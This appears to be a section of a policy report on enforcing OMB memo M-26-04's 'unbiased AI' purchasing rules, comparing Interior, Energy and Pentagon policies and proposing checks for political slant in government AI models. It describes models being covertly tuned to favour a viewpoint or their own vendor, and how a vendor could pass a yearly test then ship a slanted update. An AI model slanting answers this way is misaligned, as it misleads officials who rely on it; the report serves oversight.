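Agencies have written new policies under M-26-04, OMB's memo on unbiased AI, but there is little public evidence that anyone has enforced them. The Interior Department met the 11 March 2026 deadline with a memo signed in January. Energy followed on 8 May, and the Pentagon on 20 October.

*Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Interior Department's policy (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), calls for evaluation teams to test AI products before an award wherever feasible. It also recommends that the department make vendors return to an earlier version if a new one fails performance standards. That would help against a politically slanted update if the standards covered slant. But the policy also calls on staff to explore rewards, including bonuses, for responsibly accepting risk to buy AI faster, and it doesn't mention rewards for finding faults.

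The Energy Department's acquisition letter contains a stronger contract clause than GSA's. A model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", so the department doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a slant. Contractors must test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and verify every year that the model still complies. They must also give advance written notice of changes likely to affect neutrality and correct, at no extra cost, any material bias the department finds. If they don't, the department can withhold payment.

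The letter applies more narrowly than its clause suggests, covering only purchases in which AI is a "predominant function". Microsoft Office is its example of a product that may be exempt. For now, the letter also excludes the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories. Where the letter applies, the contractor does the testing, and the department sees a summary only if it asks for one.

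Interior's memo contains no process for staff to report answers that violate the principles, although M-26-04 requires one. Under Energy's clause, the contractor collects the reports and summarises them for the department on request. Either department may have set up a process elsewhere, but no agency appears to have published user reports or a count of them.

No agency appears to have announced that it ended a contract, withheld payment or made a vendor change a model because of a breach of the principles. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". In March 2026 Hickok wrote that the administration had taken no such action over Grok. A coalition that includes Public Citizen (2026) had by then asked OMB three times to remove Grok from federal agencies. In July Public Citizen requested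 any final decisions OMB had made on whether Grok complied (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026).

Agencies may have corrected vendors in private, and a vendor that fixed a fault quickly would give them no reason to end its contract. But outsiders can't tell whether agencies are enforcing the memo quietly or not at all. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so there may be little record of enforcement by then.

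### Which check would reveal each kind of tuning?

The table lists each way a slant can enter a model and the existing US check most likely to expose that slant. The timings assume the check works as intended.

| Route | Check most likely to reveal it | How soon | Who learns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Vendor's bias results, if the agency asks, or tests by academics and newspapers | Before purchase at best, otherwise months after release | Purchasing office, or the public |
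| Post-training | The same tests, plus an integrator's account of its own fine-tuning, if the agency asks | Before purchase at best | Purchasing office |
| System prompt | A request to see the prompt | Before purchase if the agency asks, otherwise after a conspicuous failure | Purchasing office, or users |
| Retrieval | Links in the answer, or the source summary under GSA's clause | The same day, if somebody reads them | The official using the model |
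| Later update | Vendor's notice of the change | In advance under Energy's clause, or within seven days of the vendor identifying the harm under GSA's | Contracting officer |

Nearly every check depends on someone deciding to ask or look. The tests in the first two rows could reveal a slant but not its cause, so an agency might still have no evidence of tuning. An auditor or the public would seldom be the first to learn of a problem inside an agency's own product.

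Adding more optional checks would help less than making the present ones compulsory. Suppose an agency can request two independent tests, each with a 50 percent chance of catching a particular slant, but only 30 percent of purchasing offices request them. The overall chance of detection is:

0.3 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.225

A third optional test of the same quality would raise the chance of catching political tuning from 22.5 to about 26 percent, while requiring every office to use the original two would raise it to 75 percent. In practice, a third test would probably add even less, because testers tend to think of the same obvious topics and their tests would overlap more than this calculation assumes.

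### An independent testing body

Hickok argues that the government shouldn't leave testing to companies that benefit from the results. More than 20 public purchasing professionals interviewed for Hickok's research agreed that AI evaluations should be independent. An earlier OMB memo on buying AI calls for independent evaluation, Hickok writes, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. GAO's covert tests and CAISI's scores for Chinese models suggest that public bodies have the skills to run such evaluations.

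A single testing body would also avoid much repeated work. If five developers each released four versions a year, the body would run 20 rounds of general tests. If each of the 56 agencies in the federal AI inventory tested every update to just one model, they would run 224 rounds in total. The agencies would still have to test their own prompts and files, but they could concentrate on those.

The difficulty is deciding who defines slant. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations asked GSA to drop its "unbiased AI" requirements because they were ill-defined (EPIC, 2026). A poor definition could do more harm coming from an official tester than from a single agency, because every vendor would train its models to satisfy it. GAO would be a safer place for the tester than an office under the president, because GAO works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term.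 It could also publish its grading rules in advance. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants requirements that contractors and "the relatively educated public" can understand (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

### Testing each agency's product after each update

Energy and Interior have already adopted parts of this idea. Energy's yearly check is the weaker part, because a vendor could pass in January, release a slanted update in February and not face another scheduled test until the following January. A test after every update would close that gap. The agency should test the version it uses, since that version's system prompt and search tool can change the answers.

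Most departments could spare the staff time for this work. If staff spend ten minutes writing each of 400 prompt pairs, the writing takes about 67 hours. A grader model marks the answers, and staff check 40 pairs after each of four updates a year, which adds about 27 hours at ten minutes per pair. The first year would therefore take one person a little over two working weeks, plus time to settle disagreements about what counts as uneven.

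But the agency's leaders may want a slanted model. A department trying to repeal a set of rules could write prompts that treat arguments for repeal as neutral, then certify a model whose answers favor repeal. Outside reviewers with different politics could check a sample of the prompt pairs. An inspector general could also run a few pairs of its own without telling the department, much as GAO did with the developers.

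### Publishing system prompts and written principles

xAI and OpenAI already publish some of this material, and Energy's clause obliges contractors to describe their system prompts on request. Publication costs almost nothing, and old prompts can be good evidence, as The New York Times's test of Grok showed. Written principles also give testers a promise to check, for example that a model will treat competing views with equal care.

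Vendors can reasonably object that publishing a prompt helps people get around its safety instructions. An agency could respond by publishing the parts that concern politics, sources and contested subjects, and letting an auditor read the rest. Influences outside the published prompt are harder to deal with, such as the model's training or the separate code that contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Publication therefore works best with a dated archive of every version and a repeat test whenever the prompt changes.

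### Comparing several models

OMB says agencies may request tools for comparing answers across models, and USAi already offers one. Comparison helps because a slant that seems unremarkable in one answer can stand out beside other models' answers, as Grok's stance on migration did in the Swedish election study.

Routinely comparing two models' answers would need a second licence and staff time to reconcile them, so it makes most sense for work that will reach a minister or legislature.

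Agreement between models is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because the models may share a slant. If they do, a model that treats both sides equally might look biased. Comparing models is better at finding slants peculiar to one vendor's model, including favouritism toward that vendor. When the models disagree, someone still has to read the sources.

### Protecting people who report a slant

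Insiders can reveal intent, which testing a model's answers almost never can. An engineer might know that a manager ordered a change to the training examples, and a civil servant might know that a political appointee rewrote the department's system prompt. Unnamed insiders were also the main source for reports of government doubts about Grok.

Complaints about a model's answers often go only to the vendor. Hickok objects that the vendor then decides whether anything needs fixing, and recommends a public reporting system linked to the AI incident reports that the administration's AI Action Plan calls for. US law protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a violation of law related to a contract. It is less clear whether these protections would cover an engineer whose company's model reaches the government through a reseller,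 or a report of political slant that broke no contract term.

A reporting system would be cheap to set up but could be expensive to run. If one in 1,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users complained each month, the Pentagon would receive 1,700 reports monthly. Many would come from people who just disliked an answer, and an organised group could flood the system to damage a vendor. Staff could weed out many weak complaints by sorting the reports by topic and rerunning the prompts with the political sides reversed. Fully public reports would expose what officials were working on, so an inspector general could receive the originals and publish only counts, topics and outcomes.
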